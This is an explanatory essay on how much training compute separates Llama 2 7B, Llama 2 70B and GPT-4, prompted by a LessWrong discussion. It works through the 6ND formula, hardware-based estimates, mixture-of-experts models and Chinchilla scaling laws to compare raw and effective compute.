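# What scale alone adds between 7B, 70B and GPT-4-class language models, measured in effective compute

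## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting, one small piece at a time, how a text continues. Developers train it by running large amounts of text through a neural network and adjusting the network to improve its predictions. Over the past decade, they have used far more computation for training, and the models have become far more capable. Developers also found better training methods and better text, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the extra computation alone. A short exchange on the forum LessWrong gave numerical estimates for three classes of model from 2023: models with 7 billion parameters, models with 70 billion, and GPT-4.

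### The three models

A parameter is one of the numbers that training adjusts. The straight line y = ax + b has two, a and b. Llama 2 7B has about seven billion (hence the B), and Llama 2 70B has about seventy billion. Meta released both models in July 2023. The paper *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) reports that Meta trained every size in the family on the same 2 trillion tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and splits numbers into single digits, so "2023" takes up four tokens.

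OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the model learned to predict the next token from public and licensed data, but OpenAI withheld its size, training compute, data make-up and training method. Outsiders estimate that training took about 2e25 FLOP, a 2 followed by 25 zeros. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a single multiplication. People compare numbers this large in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, so 100 times more compute is 2 OOM and 25 times more is about 1.4 OOM.

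In pre-training, the first of two training stages, the model learns to predict each next token. Its average error is called the pre-training loss. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of one quarter gives 1.39, so a lower loss means better predictions.

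Post-training then turns the text predictor into a model that carries out requests. Touvron and colleagues made Llama 2-Chat by training Llama 2 first on example answers and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning from human feedback on GPT-4.

### The exchange on LessWrong

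The comments appear under *AI Timelines*, a conversation about when AI will transform the economy. Its host, Habryka, brought together three forecasters whose median estimates for the automation of 99% of remote jobs were 4, 13 and 40 years away. The two with the shorter estimates, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra, reasoned mainly from how much compute it would take to train a system that could do those jobs, and when someone could afford it. Forecasts like theirs depend a good deal on how much capability 30 or 100 times more compute adds.

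As a rough gauge, one commenter described a clear subjective improvement from 7B to 70B and again from 70B to GPT-4, with each step representing 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude (OOM) of training compute. The commenter then extrapolated beyond GPT-4 in steps of the same size. In the commenter's example of clerical work, 70B models could only just follow routine instructions to label data or put it into a specified form, while GPT-4 could do so almost reliably. The commenter chose this example because a model that can label and rearrange data can help improve the datasets used to train later models.

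A second commenter thought the count too high, estimating that going from 7B to 70B takes 1 OOM of raw compute (the FLOP actually spent) and perhaps 1.5 OOM of "effective" compute, which also accounts for efficient use of those FLOP. For the step from 70B to GPT-4, the commenter gave a figure of 1 OOM based on OpenAI's version numbers, since Llama 2 70B was about as good as GPT-3.5, the company's previous model, but personally guessed 1.5 OOM.

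The original commenter replied that the increase in compute depends on whether training tokens increase along with parameters. Under the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 finding that the best use of compute is to increase both together, ten times the parameters go with ten times the tokens, and compute rises by 2 OOM. Meta trained every size of Llama 2 on the same number of tokens, so ten times the parameters raises compute by only 1 OOM. The smaller models are therefore over-trained, meaning they saw more text than is efficient for their size. The commenter could not see which assumptions would give 1.5 OOM. For the step to GPT-4, published estimates of raw compute gave 1.4 OOM. The commenter added that effective compute should refer to the compute needed to reach a given pre-training loss, not to how well fine-tuned models do on benchmarks.

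### How the labelling example holds up

*LlamBERT* (Csanády, Muzsai and colleagues, 2024) has since reported tests close to the commenter's illustration. It used the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and 70B and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to produce cheap labels for training small classifiers. The models marked 25,000 film reviews as positive or negative and decided whether each of 1,000 anatomical terms concerned the human nervous system.

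*FoFo* (Xia, Xing and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can put content into a specified format. Its 494 instructions demand formats such as a medical prescription laid out to a detailed standard, and an answer fails if it misses a single requirement. *FollowBench* (2023) makes instructions harder by adding constraints, and a higher score means that a model followed more constraints before failing.

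| Test | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 70B Chat | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, no example in the prompt (Csanády and colleagues) | 75.3% | 95.4% | 96.4% |
| Film reviews, two examples | 93.9% | 95.4% | not tested |
| Anatomical terms, one example | 87.5% | 96.5% | 94.6% |
| Strict formats (Xia and colleagues) | 45.4% | not tested | 91.2% |
| Accumulating constraints (*FollowBench*) | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.3 (November 2023 version) |

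The 70B model is better than "only just capable" at simple labelling. It labels film reviews about as well as GPT-4 and anatomical terms slightly better, by 19 terms in a thousand. Part of the reason is that the film-review test leaves little room for improvement. Csanády and colleagues had people re-read samples of the reviews on which their trained classifiers disagreed with the official label, and the readers matched that label less often than random guessing would have. A model that scores 96% on such a test may therefore have few real mistakes left to correct.

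The measured gap between two models can depend heavily on the prompt. The gap between 7B and 70B shrank from 20 points without examples (first row) to 1.5 points with two worked examples (second row). Without examples, the 7B model leaned toward answering "positive", and the two examples mostly corrected this. A third example made results worse again, probably because the prompt no longer fit in the model's context window.

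Results on strict formatting fit the commenter's impression better. GPT-4 meets the full list of requirements nine times in ten and the 7B model less than half the time. On FollowBench, the 70B model scores barely above the 7B one and slightly below the 13B version at 2.2, while GPT-4 scores well above all three. Xia and colleagues used GPT-4 both to draft the instructions, which people then checked, and to grade the answers, which may inflate its format results. Still, the commenter's example seems roughly right for demanding formats and too pessimistic about 70B models for plain labels.

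### Amount, improvement and cause

The original comment combines three claims that need different evidence. It states how much compute separates the models and asserts that the larger ones are clearly better. By pairing these claims, it also suggests that the additional compute made them better.

We can measure improvement from test scores without knowing the training compute, which we estimate separately from parameter and token counts, with some guesswork for GPT-4. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Touvron and colleagues report 45.3% for Llama 2 7B, 68.9% for Llama 2 70B and 86.4% for GPT-4. These scores give gains of about 24 and 18 points, regardless of how much compute each model took to train.

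The second commenter's argument from version numbers mixes the two. It matches Llama 2 70B to GPT-3.5 in quality and infers a compute gap from that match, which is only partly good. Touvron and colleagues found Llama 2 70B about level with GPT-3.5 on MMLU (68.9% against 70.0%) and on GSM8K's school mathematics problems (56.8% against 57.1%), but far behind on the HumanEval coding test (29.9% against 48.1%). The argument is also circular, because a compute gap inferred from a quality gap can't then be used to find out how much quality the compute added.

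The question of cause is the hardest because it concerns models that were never trained. Answering it would require knowing how good Llama 2 would have been with GPT-4's compute and everything else unchanged, but the largest Llama 2 model has only 70B parameters.

### Raw and effective compute

Effective compute is an attempt to measure better methods and more computation in the same unit. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI gave an early version of the idea in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They asked how much compute it would have taken to scale up the models of 2012 until they matched those of 2018. Between those years, the raw compute of the largest training runs grew by a factor of 300,000, and better methods cut the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition by a factor of 25. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase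 in effective compute, or 6.9 orders of magnitude, of which 5.5 come from raw compute and 1.4 from methods. Hernandez and Brown described this estimate as more speculative than the rest of their paper because it extends a result about image recognition to AI in general.

The factor of 25 is what later work calls a compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) defines the gain as f(C) when an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and a new method needs C/f(C) to reach the same level. With a gain of 4, the new method needs 2.5e23 FLOP to do what took the old one 1e24. The gain is written as a function of C because it can depend on the starting amount of compute. For example, a method may save proportionally much more compute in a large training run than in a small one.

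This definition depends on what "level of performance" means. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that effective compute is a relative measure, and that researchers don't agree on which kind of performance to use or when in a model's life to measure it. Pre-training loss is easy to measure and changes smoothly with compute. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But a lower loss doesn't show which tasks a model can now do. Benchmarks are closer to real use, but they are harder to measure well and scores can jump suddenly. Post-training also often raises benchmark scores a lot for little additional compute.

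The two commenters disagreed about whether to measure effective compute by loss or by benchmarks. An over-trained 7B model has less effective compute than its raw compute suggests when judged by loss, because a larger model trained on fewer tokens would have reached a lower loss with the same compute. But a 7B model with good post-training can look bigger than it is when judged by benchmarks. In the format test of Xia and colleagues, for example, Zephyr 7B scored 64.1% and Llama 2 13B Chat scored 53.3%. Both measures are reasonable, but an OOM figure for "effective compute" means little until its author says which one it uses. Loss, the original commenter's choice, seems better for a question about scale, mainly because it excludes the effects of post-training.

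### What "scale alone" means

To credit an improvement to scale alone, we have to hold data quality, the training method and post-training fixed, though the quantity of data may grow. Hernandez and Brown define scaling up in a similar way. They include more compute, the extra parameters that come with it, enough extra data to avoid overfitting, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

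The step from Llama 2 7B to 70B comes close to meeting this standard. Touvron and colleagues used the same text, the same tokenizer and nearly the same design for both. The 70B model has a more efficient form of attention (the part of the network that relates tokens to one another), and they trained it with half the learning rate, an adjustment that counts as tuning. The number of parameters grows but the amount of text does not, so even this step shows only one of the two ways to increase compute.

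Nearly everything changes between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4. A different company, OpenAI, trained GPT-4 on different data, some of it licensed, and used methods and post-training that it has not described. GPT-4 also accepts images. OpenAI has disclosed that it included part of the GSM8K training set in GPT-4's pre-training data. GPT-4 scores 92.0% on GSM8K, against 56.8% for Llama 2 70B. Some of that 35-point gap may come from training on similar problems, but the published figures do not show how much.

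How much post-training blurs the comparison depends on the task. On multiple-choice exam questions, OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on average before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, so that ability seems to come from pre-training. But on following a format, the 13B models that Xia and colleagues tested scored anywhere from 22.7% to 63.5%, a spread several times the 8-point gap between Llama 2 7B Chat and 13B Chat. For format-following, which is the commenter's own example, a gap between models of different sizes is therefore especially weak evidence that size caused it.

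Researchers usually estimate the contribution of methods by subtraction. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, they count as algorithmic progress any gain in capability that growth in compute does not explain, much as economists infer productivity from the growth that capital and labour do not explain. This works less well when compute and methods improve together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, named this as a limitation of its 2024 analysis of language models, which also left out post-training.

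Separating the effects of scale and method is harder when one depends on the other. If a new method helps only in very large training runs, a large model's gain from using it depends on both, and no subtraction will give a share for scale that holds at every size. The step to GPT-4 may include such gains, which is a reason to expect a range rather than a single figure for the effect of scale there.

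## How raw training compute is counted

Researchers count training compute mainly from the size of the model and the amount of text it trained on, or from the chips a developer used and how long they ran. Both methods work for Llama 2 because Meta published these numbers. OpenAI published none for GPT-4, so outsiders have to rely on leaked details about its chips.

### Six operations per parameter per token

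Nearly every parameter in a language model is a weight. For each token the model reads, it multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. This calculation is called the forward pass, and it ends in a prediction of the next token.

To learn from the prediction, the training program then works backwards through the network's layers. At each layer it calculates how the error would change if the weights changed, which shows how to adjust them. It also calculates how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, because the layer before it needs that result. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts each calculation at roughly the cost of the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4 FLOP per parameter. Together the two passes take 6:

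C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Text used twice in training counts twice toward D. The formula ignores the compute used to update the weights, because updates are too infrequent for it to matter. Touvron and colleagues trained Llama 2 in batches of 4 million tokens, so 2 trillion tokens required only about 500,000 updates.

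For Llama 2 the formula gives:

- 7B: 6 × 7e9 × 2e12 = 8.4e22 FLOP
- 70B: 6 × 70e9 × 2e12 = 8.4e23 FLOP

The step from 7B to 70B is a factor of ten, or 1 OOM, as the second LessWrong commenter said. To make it 1.5 OOM, Meta would have had to train the 70B model on about three times as many tokens as the 7B one. Meta did use more tokens for the larger model in the first generation of Llama, training the 7B model on 1 trillion and the 65B model on 1.4 trillion. Their training compute was about 4.2e22 and 5.5e23 FLOP, a gap of 13 times or 1.1 OOM.

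The formula is approximate, and less accurate for small models. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the network design behind all these language models, trained a translation model with 213 million parameters on about 7.5 billion tokens, so the formula gives 9.6e18 FLOP. When Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer, it got 7.0e18. Most of the difference comes from embeddings, a table in which the model looks up the numbers that stand for each token. The lookup takes no arithmetic, but the formula still counts the table's 62 million parameters. Embeddings are a much smaller share of a model with billions of parameters. The formula also omits the part of attention's arithmetic that uses no parameters and grows with the length of the text.

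Some researchers and software tools count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation instead of two, which halves the total. A factor of two is 0.3 OOM, enough to matter when the disagreement is between 1 and 1.5 OOM.

### Chips, speed and time

The hardware method multiplies four things:

C = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that the manufacturer says a chip can do. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in practice. Chips fall short of peak speed because they often wait for data from memory or other chips, and because developers can't always divide the work evenly between them. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, its guide to filling in its database of models, gives 30% to 50% as typical utilisation for large training runs.

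Developers rarely report utilisation, and only 22 models in Epoch AI's data have an estimate of it. This is the main reason Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it knows a model's size and training text. But guessing 30% when the true utilisation is 50% changes the compute estimate by a factor of only 1.7, or 0.2 OOM.

The two methods agree well for Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues report 184,320 chip-hours for the 7B model and 1,720,320 for the 70B model, all on Nvidia A100s. An A100 can do about 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training at the time. At full speed, the chips would have performed 2.1e23 and 1.9e24 FLOP in those hours. The totals from 6ND are 41% and 43% of these, well inside the normal range. The 70B model also took 9.3 times as many chip-hours as the 7B model, so chip-hours alone would also put the step at about 1 OOM.

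The number format matters more to the hardware method. A chip works faster but less precisely when it stores each number in fewer bits. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, at 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, about twice its 16-bit speed. Guessing the wrong format can therefore put an estimate off by a factor of two. Counting operations avoids this problem, but it treats 8-bit and 16-bit operations as equal. Epoch AI doesn't adjust for the possibility that a more precise operation is worth more, so two models with the same raw compute may not have had quite the same training.

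### The GPT-4 figure

Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1e25 FLOP, based on estimates of its hardware and training time. That is 25 times the compute of Llama 2 70B, or 1.4 orders of magnitude more.

Details of GPT-4's training reached the public second-hand. In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released the model, Patel and Wong (2023) of SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, published *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, which they said drew on many sources. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, the leaked data that SemiAnalysis analysed suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. Lee (2025), writing for Epoch AI in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives the same duration.

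At full speed, 25,000 A100s would produce 6.1e25 FLOP in 90 days and 6.7e25 in 100. Epoch AI's total implies 31% to 35% utilisation, which is believable for a run of this size in 2022. If utilisation was between 30% and 50%, the total is between 1.8e25 and 3.4e25 FLOP, which is 1.3 to 1.6 OOM above Llama 2 70B.

If the leak is accurate, the step from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4 must be smaller than 2 OOM, the top of the original commenter's range. A step of 2 OOM would take 8.4e25 FLOP, more than those chips could have done in 100 days at peak speed. A step of only 1 OOM would mean that OpenAI got about an eighth of the chips' peak speed, which seems unlikely for a company spending that much on one model.

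The leak could be wrong, though. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a "speculative" record, meaning the 90% confidence interval extends by a factor of 31 in either direction. Taken literally, that interval runs from slightly less compute than Llama 2 70B to more than any known training run. The label is a broad category, and the chip and time figures suggest a much narrower range, but the estimate still depends heavily on unconfirmed reports.

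Another estimate of GPT-4's compute comes from the start-up Inflection, which said that Inflection-2 took 1.0e25 FLOP to train and that its successor, Inflection-2.5, used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI assumes that Inflection-2.5 took at least as much compute as Inflection-2, because it did better across a range of benchmarks. If so, GPT-4 took at least 2.5e25 FLOP, which is close to the estimate from hardware. This is weaker support than it looks, because Inflection was a competitor and may have relied on the same public reports as everyone else.

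### Mixture-of-experts models

Counting operations would be a useful check on GPT-4's training compute, but it requires knowing how many parameters process each token. In a dense model such as Llama 2, every parameter processes every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The parameters that process a given token are called active parameters, and Epoch AI uses only those in the formula. For example, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses 50 billion of them per token takes as much compute to train, per token, as a dense 50B model.

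GPT-4 seems to be a model of this kind. Patel and Wong reported that it has more than a trillion parameters and uses only some of them at a time. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) gives a total of 1.8 trillion.

That total is about 26 times the size of Llama 2 70B, almost exactly the ratio of their training compute. Putting 1.8 trillion parameters and Llama 2's 2 trillion tokens into the formula gives 2.2e25 FLOP, nearly the same as Epoch AI's figure. This match is a misleading coincidence if only some of the parameters were active, because training on 2 trillion tokens would then have taken much less compute. In that case, the hardware estimate can be right only if GPT-4 trained on much more text than Llama 2 did.

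### Why "70B" doesn't say how much compute

In 2023, the commenters could use "7B" and "70B" as rough labels for compute because the obvious examples came from Llama 2, but within a year those labels no longer indicated even rough compute.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's next generation of models, with 8B, 70B and 405B parameters. Meta trained them on about 15 trillion tokens. For the 8B model, this gives 6 × 8e9 × 15e12 = 7.2e23 FLOP. That is 86% of the training compute of Llama 2 70B, although the 8B model is close in size to the 7B model in the original comparison.

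Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 70B also score about the same on the MMLU exam questions, at 69.4% and 68.9%. We can't conclude much from this, because Llama 3.1 8B had better data and was scored after post-training, while over-training put it at a disadvantage.

Models with the same parameter count can also differ widely in training compute. Llama 3.1 70B took 6.3e24 FLOP, 7.5 times as much as Llama 2 70B. The step from 70B to GPT-4 is therefore 1.4 OOM starting from Llama 2 but 0.5 OOM starting from Llama 3.1. The step from the small model to the 70B model is 0.9 OOM within Llama 3.1, almost the same as within Llama 2, because Meta again trained both sizes on about the same amount of text.

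For closed models too, parameter count stopped being a reliable guide to training compute. Erdil estimates from prices and response speeds that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, has around 200 billion parameters, roughly a tenth as many as GPT-4. But Epoch AI puts GPT-4o's training compute between 1e25 and 5e25 FLOP, a range that includes the estimate for GPT-4. Erdil's main explanation is that companies suddenly had far more users after GPT-4 and wanted models that were cheap to run, so they used their compute to train on more text instead of adding parameters.

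### Compute that the formula misses

For Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.8e25 FLOP, the same figure Meta states. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* calls this almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model, while the numbers above give 45. The difference may come from the Llama 2 token count, which Meta gives as 1.8 trillion in this paper and 2 trillion in the earlier one.

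6ND covers only the text that a model trains on in pre-training. Reinforcement learning adds compute in two steps: the model generates answers, which takes forward passes at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and is then trained on them at the usual 6. A developer who generates many answers but trains on only a few uses a lot of compute on text that is never counted in D. Hardware estimates also become harder, because a chip generating text spends much of its time loading parameters from memory, so the usual 30% to 50% utilisation may not apply.

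Leaving out post-training compute hardly matters for the models of 2023. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that until recently most language models used 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. The omission is therefore about 1% of the total, which is too small to see on a scale of orders of magnitude.

Training after pre-training matters more for reasoning models, which developers have trained since about September 2024 to work through problems at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that for OpenAI's first reasoning models, this extra training used 1% to 30% of the compute of the model they started from. Even 30% adds only 0.1 OOM, but the share was growing fast. Epoch AI cites one estimate that this kind of training could grow tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% to the level of pre-training in eight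 months. A count of pre-training alone may therefore miss a large part of the total for recent models.

There is no agreed rule for counting compute spent on other models that helped train the one being measured. Meta used Llama 3.1 405B to improve the 8B and 70B models during post-training, but the 7.2e23 FLOP for Llama 3.1 8B includes none of the compute used to train the 405B model. Adding all of it would make the 8B model's total over 50 times larger, which seems unreasonable because the 405B model is itself a product and also helped improve the 70B model.

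It might be fairer to add only the compute the teacher uses to write the smaller model's training text. That amount can still be large. A 405B model needs about 8.1e11 FLOP to write one token, 17 times the 4.8e10 FLOP an 8B model needs to train on it. If a developer trained a small model entirely on text from a model this large, 6ND would miss most of the compute. Meta used the teacher only in post-training, so the missing amount for Llama 3.1 8B is probably far smaller.

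Epoch AI's figures also cover only the final training run, not the experiments that developers run beforehand to choose their methods. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but probably more in total once experiments are included, because OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The final run seems the right thing to count when measuring what scale adds to a model, since the experiments mostly improve the method.

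### The estimates side by side

The table covers the two Llama families and the larger models that followed GPT-4. A minus sign in the third column means less compute than Llama 2 70B.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | OOM above Llama 2 70B | Source and method | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.4e22 | −1.0 | 6ND, from Touvron and colleagues | High |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.6e23 | −0.7 | As above | High |
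| Llama 2 34B (unreleased) | 4.1e23 | −0.3 | As above | High |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4e23 | 0 | As above | High |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2e23 | −0.1 | Epoch AI, from size and tokens | High |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3e24 | 0.9 | Epoch AI, from size and tokens | High |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | 1.7 | Stated in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | High |
| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | 1.4 | Epoch AI, from reported chips and time | Low |
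| GPT-4.5 | 6.4e25 | 1.9 | Epoch AI, apparently from benchmark scores | Low |
| GPT-4.5 | 9e25 to 7e26 | 2.0 to 2.9 | Calculated from Epoch AI's ranges for chips and time | Low |
| Grok 3 | 4.6e26 | 2.7 | Epoch AI | High, according to Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | about 5e26 | 2.8 | Epoch AI | Not given |

GPT-4.5 appears twice because the two ways of estimating its training compute give different figures. The lower figure seems to come from a method that Epoch AI uses when it knows too little about a model's training. For each benchmark, Epoch fits a curve of score against compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then uses the curve to estimate the new model's compute from its score.

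When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Llama 3 70B it gave 2.0e25 FLOP, three times the true figure and almost the same as the estimate for GPT-4. A more basic problem is that the method assumes how much capability compute adds, so using its estimates to measure that would be circular. Epoch AI advises leaving such estimates out of any study of compute and benchmark scores.

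The higher range for GPT-4.5 is based on Epoch AI's belief that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. It assumes 16-bit numbers and 30% to 50% utilisation. The bottom of the range combines all the low values and the top combines all the high ones, so the true figure is probably near the middle. The total could be higher if OpenAI trained partly with 8-bit numbers. GPT-4.5 might therefore have had 3 to 34 times the compute of GPT-4, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about scale from its lukewarm reception.

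Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 1e26 FLOP in training. Grok 4 came out later that year, and as of September 2026 Epoch AI still called its training run the largest known.

No developer or research group seems to have published an estimate of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026, and the only figures are informal guesses based on the size of data centres. The ten most recent pieces on Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which run to 3 December 2026, include a test of GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 on real office tasks, but none gives the training compute of either model. In 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he didn't expect a pre-training run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027. Nobody outside the companies can check whether he was right without figures for the newest models.

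## What scaling laws predict for each step

Llama 2 70B took ten times the compute of Llama 2 7B, but we can't work out from that ratio alone how much better it predicts text. Researchers estimate this with scaling laws. They train many small models, record the loss of each, and fit a formula that gives the loss from the number of parameters and tokens. They then use the formula to predict the loss of much larger models. We can also use it to calculate a model's effective compute, which is the least compute that could have reached its predicted loss.

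### The loss formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are the parameters and training tokens, as in C = 6ND. The other five symbols are constants that the fit determines.

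E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because most texts can continue in more than one way. A/N^α is the extra loss that arises because a model with N parameters can only approximate the perfect predictor. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, D. Both terms shrink as N and D grow, and the exponents α and β set how fast. If α is 0.35, ten times as many parameters cut A/N^α by 55%.

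The formula adds the two terms, so it assumes that extra text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. The gap it predicts between 7B and 70B depends on that assumption.

### The best split between parameters and text

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. Since C = 6ND, 1% more parameters leaves compute for about 1% fewer tokens. The size term then falls by about α% of its value and the data term rises by about β% of its value. Making the model larger pays off until the two changes are equal:

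α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Combining this with C = 6ND gives the best number of parameters for any amount of compute:

N = G × (C/6)^a, where a = β/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β))

The optimal number of tokens is C/(6N). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, so parameters and tokens both grow with the square root of compute, which is the Chinchilla rule.

Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated *a* without the formula. They got 0.50 by checking which training runs had the lowest loss at each level of compute, and 0.49 by training models of many sizes at nine fixed compute budgets. Researchers at OpenAI had earlier estimated *a* at 0.73, which favours much larger models trained on less text.

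"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its rule for dividing compute between parameters and training tokens by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla predicted every type of text in the Pile, the paper's main test collection, better than Gopher did, and scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%.

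### The corrected constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They recovered 245 of the training runs from a published graph, reading each loss from the colour of its dot to an accuracy of about 0.01. They left out five runs in which the model was trained on very little text for its size.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
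|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The original constants fitted the recovered data badly for two reasons. The 2022 paper reports β rounded to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped before it found the best values, as one of the paper's lead authors later confirmed.

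The original constants imply that the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla was trained on 20, and the two other methods also pointed to about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues also calculated that the published range for a was so narrow that justifying it would have taken some 600,000 training runs. Their own constants give about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other methods, so the calculations below rely mainly on these.

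### Converting the Llama 2 models

With 2 trillion tokens for each Llama 2 model, the corrected constants give:

- 7B: 1.8172 + 0.1815 + 0.0660 = 2.065
- 70B: 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0660 = 1.965

These losses are in nats, units based on the natural logarithm. A loss of 2.065 corresponds to the same average uncertainty as a choice among 7.9 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.965 to a choice among 7.1. The data term is the same for both models, so the whole gap of 0.10 comes from model size.

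A model's effective compute is the least compute that would reach its loss. If a developer always uses the best split of compute between parameters and tokens, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above E. A loss of 2.065 then takes about 20 billion parameters, 380 billion tokens and 4.5e22 FLOP. A loss of 1.965 takes about 87 billion parameters, 1.6 trillion tokens and 8.2e23 FLOP. That is 18 times as much compute, so the step is 1.26 OOM of effective compute. E doesn't affect this result because it is the same for the real model and the ideal one.

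The effective step is larger than the raw step of 1 OOM because the 7B model is heavily over-trained, at 286 tokens per parameter compared with about 29 for the 70B model. Meta used 8.4e22 FLOP to train the 7B model, nearly twice the minimum needed to reach the same loss. For the 70B model, the excess was only 2%. The extra training can still be worthwhile, because a small model costs less to run for as long as people use it.

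Training on too little text also wastes compute. Gopher was trained on about one token per parameter, and the corrected constants imply that a model with the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters could have reached the same loss with half the compute.

With the original constants, the step is 1.08 OOM, or 1.01 if they are rounded as in the 2022 paper. They imply a higher optimal ratio of text to parameters, so less of the 7B model's training counts as waste. With the corrected constants, a 7B model's loss can never fall below 1.999, so it can't match the 70B model however much text it is trained on. It could match the 70B model under the original constants, but only after more than 400 trillion tokens.

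### How well the formula handles over-training

Most of the difference between 1.0 and 1.26 OOM comes from over-training, so it matters whether the formula still works for models trained on hundreds of tokens per parameter. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) tested 5 to 640 tokens per parameter, a range that includes both Llama 2 models, and found that loss stayed predictable. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) trained a 150-million-parameter model on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and larger models on up to 1,000. Loss kept falling, but each further reduction took far more text than the last. Touvron and colleagues also saw no sign that any Llama 2 model had stopped improving by 2 trillion tokens.

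The penalty is much larger for newer small models. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. With the corrected constants, an ideally proportioned model could have reached the same loss with 1.3e23 FLOP, less than a fifth of the 7.2e23 FLOP Meta used. The step from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B is therefore 1.45 OOM of effective compute (1.30 with the original constants), compared with 0.9 OOM of raw compute. These figures are less reliable than those for Llama 2 because the tests didn't cover ratios as high as 1,900 tokens per parameter for models of this size. They also exclude any gain from improvements in Meta's training text.

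### What the two commenters assumed

The disagreement over the step from 7B to 70B comes mostly from different assumptions about training text.

| What the step compares | OOM |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, raw compute | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, effective compute, original constants | 1.08 |
| Llama 2, effective compute, corrected constants | 1.26 |
| Two ideally proportioned models, under OpenAI's earlier rule | 1.37 |
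| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, effective compute, corrected constants | 1.45 |
| Two ideally proportioned models, under the Chinchilla rule | 2.0 |

The original commenter's 2 OOM is correct if the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size. The commenter had in mind earlier 7B models, which were trained on much less text than Llama 2 7B. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 7B model trained on 140 billion tokens has a predicted loss of 2.17, and a 70B model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a predicted loss of 1.97. That gap of 0.20 is twice the gap between the Llama 2 models. The 1 OOM and 2 OOM figures are therefore for improvements of different sizes, and 2 OOM is too high for the two Llama 2 models.

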